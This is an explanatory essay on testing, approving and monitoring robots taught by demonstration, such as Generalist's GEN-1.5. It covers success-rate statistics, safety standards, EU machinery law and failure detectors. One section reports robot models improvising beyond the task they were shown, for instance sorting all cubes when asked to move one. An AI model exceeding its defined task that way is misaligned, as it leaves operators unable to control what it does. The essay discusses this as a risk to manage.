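A test that allows no failures also rejects many good robots. One with a true success rate of 99.5% would pass the 299-rollout test only 22% of the time. The tester can instead allow one failure in 473 rollouts, or two in 628, and still be 95% confident that the robot succeeds at least 99% of the time.

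However, the tester has to choose one of these plans in advance. If the tester starts with the 299-rollout plan but continues to 473 after one failure, a robot with a 99% success rate has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, warn that adding trials after an inconclusive result in this way is p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired answer.

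The formula also assumes that test conditions resemble working conditions. If all 299 boxes come from one stack, on one table, under the same lights, the result applies only to those conditions. If the next delivery of cardboard is stiffer, every box could fail.

### GEN-1's unbroken runs

The same calculation can run backwards, from a streak without failures to the highest failure rate it leaves plausible. For a small failure rate *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3. The upper bound at 95% confidence is therefore about

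f ≤ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It applies to five of the six runs that Generalist filmed with GEN-1. The sixth, an hour of packing car parts into kits, has no published count.

| Task | Length of run | Upper bound on failures | Upper bound if this was the best of ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 0.3% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
| Servicing robot vacuums | 200 | 1.5% | 2.6% |
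| Packing phones | 100 | 3% | 5.3% |
| Folding shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 6% |

The last column is there because companies show their best videos. If Generalist filmed ten runs and published the longest, the chance that at least one was clean is 1 − (1 − *pⁿ*)¹⁰. Setting this to 5% replaces the 3 in the rule with about 5.3. Generalist does not say how many runs it filmed.

The possibility that Generalist showed only its best take matters less for the longest run. A robot that succeeded on 99% of blocks would pack 1,800 in a row about once in 70 million tries, so no plausible number of retakes could explain that video. A robot that succeeded on 98% of boxes would fold 200 in a row in only 1.8% of runs, but if Generalist had filmed 50 runs, there would be a 59% chance of at least one success.

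The runs would also be unlikely if the success rate were exactly 99%. The chance of a run without a failure would be 13% for 200 boxes, 13% for 200 vacuums and 37% for 100 phones, and the chance of getting all three at the first try would be less than 1%. Either the true rates are higher than 99%, which Generalist's "99%+" allows, or the company chose good runs to show, or some failures did not end a run.

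The last possibility is realistic because Generalist counts tasks done "without intervention". If the robot folded a shirt badly and moved on to the next one, nobody would have had to intervene. The bounds in the table therefore apply to how often a person had to intervene, and the rate of badly finished work could be higher.

### What "59% (±10% std. dev.)" can mean

Generalist does not say how many rollouts produced GEN-1.5's 59%, or the 83% after ten gradient steps, which has a standard deviation of 9%. Without those counts, readers cannot tell which of several things the ±10 describes.

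The 10 points could be the standard deviation across the ten tasks, in which case most tasks would fall between about 49% and 69%. The standard error of the average would then be smaller, at 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 points, and the average for tasks similar to these ten would plausibly lie between 52% and 66%.

If Generalist instead repeated the whole ten-task test several times and the average itself varied by 10 points, a single repetition could easily give anything from 39% to 79%.

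Part of the spread must come from chance. The standard deviation of a success rate measured with *n* rollouts is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

With 20 rollouts per task, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of 11 points at a 59% success rate and 8.4 points at 83%, close to the reported 10 and 9. The reported figures would therefore fit ten equally difficult tasks with about 20 rollouts each, but they would fit just as well if Generalist ran many more rollouts on tasks of unequal difficulty. A customer can't tell from these figures whether opening a jar is easier for the robot than unzipping a pouch.

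If the 66.5% success rate after a single gradient step is the share of successful attempts on one task, rounded to one decimal place, it must come from at least 155 rollouts, the smallest number that can produce that figure. It could also be an average of several tests or include partial credit. Even with 155 rollouts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 74%.

The difference between 59% and 83% is much less likely to be due to chance. Even if Generalist ran only five rollouts per task with each method, the 24-point gap would be 2.7 times its standard error. An operator would need about 55 rollouts with each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap this large on a single task.

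### Jobs with several steps

Small error rates add up over a longer job. With an 83% success rate per step, a robot finishes only 39% of five-step jobs. Even at 99% per step, it fails about 5% of them (0.99⁵ ≈ 0.95).

Retries can recover much of this loss. If the robot may try a step three times and succeeds 59% of the time, it fails only when all three attempts fail:

1 − 0.41³ ≈ 0.93

A job with five such steps would then succeed 70% of the time, compared with 7% without retries. But retries only help if the robot notices that it has failed. If it misses one failure in five and carries on as if the lid were off, success per step falls from 93% to 85%. Retrying also can't fix an irreversible failure, such as a smashed jar.

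Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the robot always opens loose lids and never opens tight ones, and 59% of the jars have loose lids. Three attempts at each jar then succeed no more often than one. But dependence can raise the success rate for the five-step job. If every step works in good lighting and fails in bad lighting, a robot with an 83% success rate per step also finishes 83% of its jobs.

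GEN-1.5 can already correct mistakes during a rollout, so its 59% may include some retries. The remaining failures would then be the ones it did not notice or could not undo, so further retries would help less than the formula predicts. A tester can avoid all these assumptions by running the whole job and recording how many retries each step took.

### Comparing two models

A tester often needs to know which of two versions is better, for example whether 50 demonstrations worked better than one. For success rates between 25% and 75%, the 95% margin of error on each rate is roughly 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of rollouts, so 50 rollouts give a margin of about 14 percentage points either way.

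Snyder and colleagues ran a model called Octo 100 times in a toy kitchen where distracting objects were rare and 100 times where they were more common. It put a carrot on a plate in 68% of attempts in the first condition and 59% in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant. They estimate that reliably judging a difference of that size would take up to 500 attempts in each condition. In a towel-folding test where one version succeeded 56% of the time and the other 92%, about 20 attempts with each were enough to tell them apart.

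They therefore recommend sequential tests, which check the evidence after every pair of rollouts and stop once it is strong enough. The stopping rule accounts for the repeated checks, so the risk of a false conclusion stays at the chosen level, unlike when an ordinary test is continued after a bad result.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend the idea to partial credit. Each rollout gets a score between 0 and 1, and the evidence X that the new model is better starts at 1. After each pair of rollouts, the tester updates it:

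X ← X × (1 + ξ(r_new − r_old))

Here r_new and r_old are the two scores, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method adjusts using earlier results. With ξ at 0.5, the evidence X grows by a factor of 1.5 when the new model succeeds and the old one fails, halves when the reverse happens, and stays the same when they tie. The test stops when X reaches 20. With ξ still at 0.5, eight wins in a row for the new model would be enough. If the new model is no better, X does not grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

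Partial credit makes the test faster because a model that gets the lid half off scores higher than one that never moves. On data from the Toyota study, the method needed 598 simulated rollouts instead of 2,000, and 286 real ones instead of 500.

The Toyota study compared models pretrained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations with models trained from scratch on one task. Its researchers ran 1,800 real and more than 47,000 simulated rollouts, with 50 real ones for each combination of task, model and test condition. The pretrained models matched the others with a third to a fifth of the task data. This is evidence from outside Generalist for the company's claim that pretraining reduces the data needed for a new task. The researchers also warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, because they use too few trials to detect the effects they report.

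*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) let testers at seven universities choose their own tasks instead of giving them a fixed set. In each comparison, a tester ran two unidentified models one after the other in the same scene and recorded which did better. The researchers ranked seven publicly available models from 612 comparisons. To check the ranking, they had the testers run all seven models on every task, 4,284 rollouts in total. The ranking from the comparisons was closer to this full result than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 tasks and 44 rollouts per model.

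A ranking like this can help a customer choose a robot model, but the best model on average may be poor at opening a particular jar. Atreya and colleagues also note that their method makes it hard to change only one condition at a time, such as the camera angle. Measuring how far the jar can be moved before the robot misses it still requires a controlled test.

### Testing in simulation

A computer can run thousands of simulated rollouts overnight, without anyone having to reset the jar. Some simulators calculate the physics of a reconstructed scene. Others are world models, neural networks that predict what the robot's cameras would see after each movement, so the robot's model can act inside a generated video.

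Both kinds can rank models well. The world model in *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced the RoboArena ranking of eight models almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.989, and needed 100 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for six models over 540 simulated attempts. Simulation can also help decide when to stop training. In one task in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025), a model's success peaked after 5,000 training steps and then fell sharply, both in the simulator and on the robot.

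Simulated and real success rates can differ even when they are highly correlated. In *SimFoundry* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0 stacked dishes in 100% of real attempts but only 34% of simulated ones. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in reconstructed scenes produced the correct ranking of three models on two tasks, but most of the simulated success rates were 7 to 14 points below the real ones.

Learned world models tend to err in the other direction, which is more dangerous for a user. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports that two such models made tasks easier than they are in reality. According to *DreamTrue* (2026), a world model may show a robot completing a task after its grasp has failed. That paper's improved model reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of that size is small enough to distinguish a robot that succeeds 59% of the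 time from one that succeeds 83% of the time, but too large to distinguish 95% from 99%.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use real rollouts to correct the simulator. They run *n* scenes both on the robot and in simulation, and *N* more in simulation only. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(average of the N simulated scores) + (average of real minus simulated score over the n pairs)

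If the simulator gives 70% and the robot scores 10 points lower than the simulator in the paired scenes, the estimate is 60%. With 60 paired scenes and hundreds of extra simulated ones, the researchers needed 20% to 25% fewer real rollouts for the same precision.

The saving disappeared when they tested one model only from starting positions where it usually succeeded. The correlation between simulated and real results fell to about −0.05, so the simulator could no longer predict which real attempts would go better. A robot close to 99% reliability is likely to pose the same problem, since the simulator would have few failures to predict. Simulation may therefore help an operator choose among ten clips of the jar, but the operator would still have to run the 299 rollouts for the chosen clip on the robot.

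## Approving a newly taught task before it is used

Rollouts show how often a robot completes a task. Before the robot does that task at work, somebody also has to decide which objects it may touch, how fast it may move and what it must never do. A demonstration lasting a few seconds leaves most of these limits unspecified.

### What a demonstration leaves open

One of GEN-1.5's ten test tasks was brushing a cube into a bowl. Suppose the cube is red and nothing else is on the table. The person in the clip may have wanted to put that cube in the bowl, clear the table or collect red things, and would have moved the same way in each case. For any two possible goals A and B, the clip changes their relative probability as follows:

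P(A | clip) / P(B | clip) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(clip | A) / P(clip | B)]

The last fraction compares how well the two goals predict the recorded movements. If both predict the movements equally well, the fraction equals 1 and the clip doesn't help decide which goal is right. Fifty recordings of the same scene wouldn't help either, but a recording of a different scene might. For example, if the person leaves a blue cube on the table, clearing the table was not the goal, and if they also leave a red pen, neither was collecting red things.

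Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), where they tried to infer the reward (a numerical score for outcomes) that someone's behavior maximizes. Many rewards fit any given behavior, including a reward of zero for everything, which makes all actions equally good. To choose among them, they had to add assumptions, such as a preference for simple rewards. A model like GEN-1.5 doesn't calculate rewards this way, but its pretraining probably acts like those assumptions by making some goals more likely than others before the model sees the clip. This could be why models that had learned to place one block sometimes sorted several.

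A model can also learn the right movement for the wrong reason. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light and ignore the road. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the network may not brake for a pedestrian. Checking its predictions against recordings would not reveal the problem, because the light in the recordings always matches the driver's braking. The researchers found the mistake by letting the network act or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations.

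SimpleICL made a similar mistake when it reached for the place where the video had shown the object. In the cube task, if a colleague always put the cube down just before the demonstration began, the model might treat a hand leaving the table as the signal to start. A reviewer can check for such errors by changing one thing at a time, including things that shouldn't matter.

Most clips also don't show what to avoid. For example, the person brushing the cube had no reason to show that the robot should wait if someone reaches across the table.

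### Improvisation as a strength and a liability

When Generalist released GEN-1, it said that emergent behavior can be a strength but "at times a liability". The model had shaken a bag to settle an object inside it, tidied misplaced items and reached for falling objects, all without being trained to. Generalist explained that such actions have real physical consequences, that users define success differently for each task and workflow, and that what a robot should not do may matter more than what it must do. The company said it aimed to improve its methods for steering the models toward what users want, but did not describe those methods.

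The same movement can help or harm. A robot that reaches for a falling phone may save it, but its gripper may also hit the hand of a person trying to catch it.

Much of the robot's usefulness comes from movements that nobody demonstrated. While GEN-1 was sorting car parts, a washer sometimes slipped in its gripper. The robot could put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partway into a slot to get a better grip, or use its other hand. If a reviewer approved only the demonstrated movements, the robot would have to stop at every slip and wait for help.

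Approving limits on what the robot may do makes more sense than approving specific movements. For example, a reviewer could let the robot regrasp the washer in any way, as long as it touches nothing outside the parts tray. Such limits may matter most for the fastest teaching methods, because the robot's improvisation gets stronger with fewer gradient steps.

### Limits that do not depend on the model

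Some limits can work even if the model makes a mistake. In a robot workplace, the model chooses the movements, while separate safety functions check them and slow or stop the arm when necessary. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second part of the international standard ISO 10218, covers several of these functions:

- monitoring the robot's speed
- stopping it when a protective device detects a person
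- keeping a minimum distance between the robot and people
- limiting the force of any contact

The first part of the standard covers the robot itself. It now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in 2011, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. It also divides robots into two classes and specifies how to measure the maximum force of those in Class I, according to ANSI, the American standards institute. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the old standard set one reliability level for all safety functions, while the new one gives each its own default level, which a designer can replace after a detailed risk assessment.

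The minimum distance depends on how far the person and the robot can move before the robot stops. In simplified form:

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, t_r is the time the system needs to react, t_s is the time the robot needs to brake, and d_s is how far it moves while braking. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 meters per second toward a robot moving at 1 meter per second. If the system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot then brakes in 0.4 seconds over 20 centimeters, the distance between them must be at least 1.1 meters. If the robot moves at a quarter of its speed and brakes equally hard, 36 centimeters is enough. Real installations add extra distance to allow for outstretched arms and sensor errors.

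The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It also forbids changes to the machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during a learning phase. A person may therefore teach the robot to brush a cube, but the lesson must not raise the force limit, whatever the clip shows.

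However, safety functions are much better at protecting people than at preventing mistakes in the work. A robot that moves gently enough not to hurt someone's hand can still knock over a glass or put the cube in the wrong bowl.

### An approval procedure

A factory could let every worker record clips of a new task but allow only trained staff to load them. Generalist says anyone can work with a robot if people can show it what to do, but that doesn't mean anyone should be able to put a new task into use. The European Union already requires machines whose operating modes need different protective measures to have a lockable selector or another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators. Teaching could be one of those modes.

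The teacher then writes down what the clip cannot show. For the cube, half a page would do:

- Goal: the red cube ends up in the white bowl.
- Tools and objects: the robot may touch the brush, cube and bowl, and nothing else.
- Limits: the arm stays over the marked part of the table and moves no faster than the approved speed.
- Stopping: the robot stops if a person reaches into the marked area, and waits for help after three failed attempts.

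The teacher should note beside each line what enforces it. A safety function can enforce the speed limit, but it can't distinguish the brush from a pen, so someone has to clear everything else off the table.

Next, the operator stores exactly what will run. With physical prompting, this means the clip, the model version and the settings, because the same clip may produce different behavior after a model update. With fine-tuning, it means the new weights. Changing even one frame of the clip changes its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, so the controller can detect the change and block the clip. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to identify the software they need to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to their software or configuration. It is unclear whether a demonstration clip counts as software or configuration, but keeping a record of it takes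 almost no effort.

The first rollouts should be slow and gentle, with a foam cube in place of the real object if that object could break or hurt someone. Cutting the speed from 1 meter per second to 0.25 reduces the arm's kinetic energy to a sixteenth, because energy rises with the square of speed. But slow tests don't show how the robot will behave at full speed. Generalist notes that faster movement changes friction, blurs camera images and leaves less time to react. The tester should therefore raise the speed in stages and repeat part of the test at each stage.

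Someone other than the teacher then compares the results with the written statement and signs the approval. The approval should name the robot, objects and place it covers, and state whether a person must be present.

Finally, the company has to decide which changes void the approval. A new clip, model version, gripper or type of object clearly should. If only the lighting changes, repeating some of the rollouts may be enough. Combining approved clips also creates a new task, because the model generates the movements that connect them. A library of 20 approved clips contains 380 ordered pairs, and approving each clip separately gives little evidence that any pair will work.

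### What a reviewer can learn from a clip, an hour of data or a program

| Question | 12-second clip | One hour of data | Conventional program |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much is there to check? | About 1,200 movement commands | About 360,000, at the same rate | Every instruction and setting |
| Does it show the intended movement? | One example | Many examples | Yes, step by step |
| Does it show how to handle variations? | Hardly | Those in the recordings | Those the programmer planned for |
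| Does it state what to avoid? | No | Rarely | Yes, where the programmer wrote a limit |
| Can a reviewer predict what happens in a new situation? | Only by testing | Only by testing, but gaps in the data suggest what to test | Often, by reading the code |

The clip used to teach a task determines only a small part of the robot's behavior. A reviewer can watch a 12-second clip ten times in two minutes and notice nearly everything in it, but most of the behavior comes from the model's weights, which nobody can read like a program, and from pretraining recordings that a customer doesn't have.

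An hour of data takes at least 30 times as long to review as those ten viewings, but it also reveals more. If the cube is on the left in every recording, the reviewer knows to test the task with the cube on the right. If the model also practiced the task by reinforcement learning, the reviewer should ask for the scoring rule to check what the training rewarded.

A reviewer can read a conventional program and see that the arm never moves faster than a certain speed or that it stops when a sensor fails. This lets the reviewer rule out many movements without running the robot, although the code may still contain mistakes, and a program that uses a neural network to find objects is only partly readable. When the task is taught with a clip, the reviewer has to rely on rollouts and independent safety functions to rule out movements.

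### What the rules require when the task changes

ISO's definition of a robot application includes the arm, the gripper, the objects the robot handles and its task program. A robot that switches from brushing cubes to opening glass jars therefore becomes part of a different application, even if its arm is unchanged. A demonstration clip takes the place of a task program, so it seems reasonable to treat the clip as one.

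According to the standard, the risk depends on the use as well as the machine. For example, a small hot bolt can be a more dangerous load than a large box of paper tissues. The standard also avoids the term "collaborative robot", because only an application, not an arm on its own, can be validated as suitable for working alongside people. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it doesn't cover a robot taught at home.

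The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies throughout the EU from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must assess the risks of a machine's intended use and foreseeable misuse. If the machine's behavior is meant to evolve, they must also consider foreseeable hazards from those changes. A manufacturer of teachable robots therefore has to consider what customers will teach them.

When a customer teaches a new task, the main legal question is whether this is a "substantial modification". A change to the software or other digital parts of a machine can be one, but only if all of these conditions hold:

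- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- Dealing with that risk requires guards or protective devices that alter the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Teaching a robot to brush a cube would probably not qualify if the manufacturer sold the robot for handling light objects. Teaching it to use a knife might, if people then needed a new guard to protect them. In that case, the business that taught the task would take on the manufacturer's obligations for the machine, including declaring that it meets the requirements. A private person who modifies a robot for their own use would not take on these obligations.

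The Regulation has additional rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the term. Intertek (2025), a testing company, says the term covers much more than many technologists would assume. A robot that updates its own weights while it works fits the term well. Fine-tuning is harder to classify, because a person starts it and the weights then stay fixed. Physical prompting changes what the robot does without changing its weights. IBF Solutions reported that the European Commission had released only draft chapters of its guide to the Regulation, so manufacturers may at first have to decide for themselves which methods count.

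If physical prompting does count, the control system must keep the robot within its "defined task and movement space". Enforcing a movement space is fairly easy, but enforcing a defined task is harder when the robot improvises. If somebody asks for one cube in the bowl and the robot sorts all the cubes by color, it has gone beyond its task, even if the result is harmless. A manufacturer could define the task more broadly, as moving light objects within the marked area, but then the rule would add little to the limit on movement.

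Self-evolving machine learning needs an outside assessment when it performs a safety function. EUROGIP, a French occupational safety body, lists anti-collision devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of AI that affects safety. If GEN-1.5 only moves the arm and a conventional system stops it, the requirement would probably not apply. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep the taught behavior separate from the safety functions.

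The EU amended these rules in July 2026, taking machinery out of the direct scope of most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendment. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers can rely on standards for the AI Act.

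The amendment also clarifies that AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if a machine uses it only for automation, convenience or better performance. A model that moves a robot arm may or may not count, depending on whether independent limits make its failures harmless. Even if it does count, the high-risk rules apply only to machines in categories that already require outside assessment, including some where the manufacturer can avoid that assessment by following a standard. The UK government expects few current machines to qualify, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026).

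The trade unionists Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that the amendment leaves workers' protections uncertain for two years. They argue that standards can't replace protections that the law doesn't guarantee, and that those who design, make and deploy the technology are responsible for the new risks. Their example is a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognize a person and keeps no record explaining why. With physical prompting, a worker's ten-second clip may be the last thing that changed before an accident. A signed record of who set the limits and which version ran would make it harder to blame that worker for somebody else's decision.

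### Whether a task could be approved in seconds

An engineer could assess a whole range of tasks in advance, such as moving dry, blunt objects of up to 500 grams within a marked area at up to 250 millimeters per second. When someone records a new clip, software could check within seconds that the teacher has permission, the recorded movements stay in the area and the objects are on an approved list.

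The best argument for this is that the robot's speed, force and reach stay the same whichever of these tasks it does. The Machinery Regulation seems to allow it, because a change the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification. A quick procedure may also be safer in practice than a slow one, because people will be tempted to skip a week-long approval when teaching takes ten seconds.

The objects a robot handles are the main difficulty in approving a new task. A force limit that protects people from a blunt object may not protect them from a sharp one, so software that mistakes a craft knife for a pen could approve an unsafe task. A force of 50 newtons produces a pressure of 0.5 newtons per square millimeter when spread over a square centimeter of skin, but 50 newtons per square millimeter through an edge 10 millimeters long and 0.1 millimeters wide.

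The approved list would also have to cover everything the robot can reach, because a model that has swept with a banana might use a screwdriver that someone left on the table. Checking only the clip would miss this.

It therefore seems reasonable to approve a task in seconds if the robot will only attempt it with harmless objects while a person watches and someone keeps the area clear. The robot still has to complete the rollouts before it is allowed to work unattended. Most of the time saved on approval comes from doing one risk assessment for many tasks.

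### Testing whether a model recognizes dangerous tasks

Speed and force limits can't detect a task that is dangerous because of the objects involved. Brushing cubes into a bowl takes about the same movements as brushing pills into a bowl of candy. Researchers call the ability to recognize such dangers semantic safety.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a test of this ability that draws on pictures of real scenes and hospital injury reports. It is named after Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots follow laws written in plain language. In 2009, roboticists said they could not build such laws into a robot because nobody knew how to program English sentences. Models that understand language make this possible, and the researchers gave them "constitutions", written rules for a robot's behavior. They also had models generate and amend these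 rules. With the best generated constitution, the models' judgments matched people's in 84.3% of cases.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) tests models on decisions that robots and AI systems face in science fiction. A constitution generated from these stories raised agreement with people's choices from 79.4% to 95.8%. Both results date from March 2025, so they are weak evidence of how today's models would score.

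The tests also measure judgment rather than movement. A model may correctly answer that pills don't belong in candy, while the model that controls the arm follows a clip and mixes them anyway. One solution is to have a separate vision-language model check each clip against a constitution before approval.

Suppose 100 out of 10,000 taught tasks are dangerous, and the screening model correctly classifies 84% of the safe tasks and 84% of the dangerous ones. It would flag 84 dangerous tasks and miss 16. It would also flag 1,584 safe tasks, so about 95% of its warnings would be false alarms. A person would have to review about a sixth of all tasks, which may be acceptable when each clip lasts a few seconds. Speed and force limits might make some of the 16 missed tasks harmless, but they would not make the pills example safe.

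## Watching the robot at work and correcting it

A robot that has passed its tests and received approval will still fail sometimes. Someone has to notice each failure, correct it and restart the robot. How much work this takes depends on the success rate and the pace of the task.

In the simplest arrangement, a person stands beside the robot and can see the whole scene and pick up a jar lid that has rolled off the table. Alternatively, a remote operator watches camera images from several robots, which can be in different buildings, and takes control when one gets stuck. The remote operator has to work within the limits of teleoperation, though, and can't retrieve anything the arm can't reach. In either arrangement, failure-detection software can monitor every attempt, stop the robot when something seems wrong and call a person.

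### How many robots one person can cover

At Generalist's 12.1 seconds per box, GEN-1 could fold about 300 boxes an hour if nothing interrupted it. Suppose a robot makes *n* attempts an hour with success rate *p*, and each failure takes a person *m* minutes to fix. One person can then cover this many robots:

R = 60 / (n × (1 − p) × m)

The table's figures are based on an assumed one minute to fix each failure and on the pace of box folding for all three success rates, although the 59% and 83% come from GEN-1.5's short tasks.

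| Success rate | Failures per hour at 300 attempts | Robots per person | Successes per hour if the robot waits for each fix | Robots per person if the robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 123 | 0.5 | 58 | 1.5 |
| 83% | 51 | 1.2 | 135 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 3 | 20 | 283 | 21 |

At a 59% success rate, each hour of robot work creates 123 minutes of repairs, enough to keep two people busy. One person who could do the task by hand in 12 seconds would finish all 300 in the same hour.

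The third column assumes that the robot keeps working while people fix its earlier failures elsewhere. If it has to wait for them, it makes fewer attempts and so fewer mistakes. One person can then keep up with a robot that succeeds 59% of the time, but the robot completes only about one task a minute.

Twenty robots per person is also too many in practice, because that person would never have a free minute. If failures arrive at random and at a constant rate, the average wait for help is

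W = m × ρ / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the time the person is busy. With 10 robots at 99%, a robot waits about half a minute for help. With 18, it waits four and a half minutes.

The time per fix matters as much as the success rate. If a fix takes ten seconds, one person can cover almost three robots even at a 59% success rate. The number of attempts matters too. A robot that opens ten jars a day at that rate fails about four times, which hardly bothers someone already working nearby.

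### How failure detectors work

A detector scores each moment of an attempt and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. In *SAFE* (2025), Gu, Ju and colleagues calculate the score from activations, the numbers inside the robot model's network. They train a small second network on activations from successful and failed attempts. This second network adds less than a millisecond of computing because the robot model already calculates the activations.

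Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, use activations to estimate how much of the task remains, and need only successful attempts for training. Their score is

s_t = r_t − (1 − t/μ)

Here r_t is the estimated share of the task that remains at time t, and μ is the average length of a successful attempt. If opening a jar normally takes ten seconds, 20% of the task should remain after eight seconds. If the estimate is 70%, the score is 0.5, which means the robot is far behind schedule.

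*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) also looks at the robot's plans. Many robot models plan a stretch of movement, carry out the first part and then plan again, so successive plans overlap. One score measures how much the overlapping parts disagree. If they keep disagreeing, the robot is probably in trouble. A second score measures how far the model's activations are from those in the fine-tuning data, which helps to catch a robot that repeats the same failed movement smoothly. Both scores can miss a robot that confidently does the wrong thing, which could happen with physical prompting if the model competently performs a different task from the one in the clip.

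In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) describe a detector that predicts how the scene will change if the robot carries out its planned movements, then scores the predicted scene. To test whether the plan mattered, they replaced it with one from another attempt at the same task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, fell from 76% to 67%.

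Several of these systems combine two detectors. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), uses one to detect erratic movements and a vision-language model to detect attempts that are making no progress. It flags a failure if either raises an alarm. The system in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) stops the robot only if both the scene looks unfamiliar and the model's movements are uncertain. If two independent detectors each catch 70% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of successes, acting on either alarm catches 91% of failures and wrongly flags about 10% of successes, while requiring both catches 49% of failures and wrongly flags 0.25% of successes.

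Researchers usually set the threshold by running the detector on successful attempts and choosing a level that only a small share of them, say 5%, ever exceeds. This limits false alarms as long as later attempts resemble the ones used for calibration, but it doesn't limit how many failures the detector will miss.

### Detection rates, false alarms and warning time

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared failure detectors on simulated tasks, with thresholds that gave false alarms in 5% of successful attempts. The table shows the share of failures each detector had caught by different points in the attempt. Robometer is a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that judges progress from video.

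| Detector | A quarter of the way | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Probes | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, judging each moment separately | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory of earlier moments | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | 0% | 34% | 62% | 72% |

All four missed about a quarter of the failures or more. Progress Probes detected the failures it caught an average of 60% of the way through the attempt. In a ten-second task, that leaves four seconds, enough time to stop the arm but not for a person to walk over.

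False alarms become a bigger problem as the robot improves. If a robot makes 300 attempts an hour and its detector catches 64% of failures but also flags 5% of successes, then at a 59% success rate the detector would raise about 79 correct alarms and 9 false ones an hour. At a 99% success rate, it would raise about 2 correct alarms and 15 false ones, and would still miss one failure. A detector for a very reliable robot needs a false alarm rate well below 1%, and measuring a rate that low takes hundreds of successful attempts.

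Liu and colleagues tested the detector on a real robot and measured a balanced accuracy of 71% for folding cloth, 80% for picking up cubes and 90% for stacking plates. They had trained it on successful and failed attempts at each task. They only recorded its alarms, so the results don't show whether stopping the robot would have prevented damage.

### Tasks the detector has never seen

A robot that people can teach in seconds will often do tasks that are new to its failure detector. Gu and colleagues tested a detector on new tasks using 13 tasks on a real arm, training it on ten and testing it on the other three. They measured how often it scored a randomly chosen failed attempt higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing would give 50%. The detector reached 86.8% on familiar tasks but only 64.2% on new ones. In simulation, its score dropped only from 81% to 78%. The researchers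 suggest that the drop was larger on the real arm because the real tasks were more varied and failed in less similar ways.

Bhardwaj and colleagues report a much better result. On real tasks that the detectors had not seen, Progress Probes scored 81% on a similar measure, against 60% and 51% for the two versions of SAFE. However, the researchers had fine-tuned the robot model on all six tasks, with 60 demonstrations each. Gu and colleagues had not fine-tuned the robot model on their tasks, so their 64% is the better guide to how a detector would perform on a robot that has just received its first demonstration.

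The 81% also comes from only 20 attempts per task. On pouring coffee beans, the detector scored 84% when trained without that task but 26%, worse than guessing, when trained with it. This suggests that the results for single tasks are unreliable.

Training a detector on the new task takes longer than teaching the task. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures per task. A robot with a 59% success rate fails 30 times in about 73 attempts, which take 15 minutes at the pace of box folding. At a 99% success rate, 30 failures take about 3,000 attempts, or ten hours. The method of Seligmann and colleagues needs no failures, but it needs fine-tuning data, which a prompted task doesn't have, and processing that data took about an hour for one task. Progress Probes could take the normal length of a task from the demonstration clip, but a single clip shows one person's pace and not how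 much the robot's pace varies.

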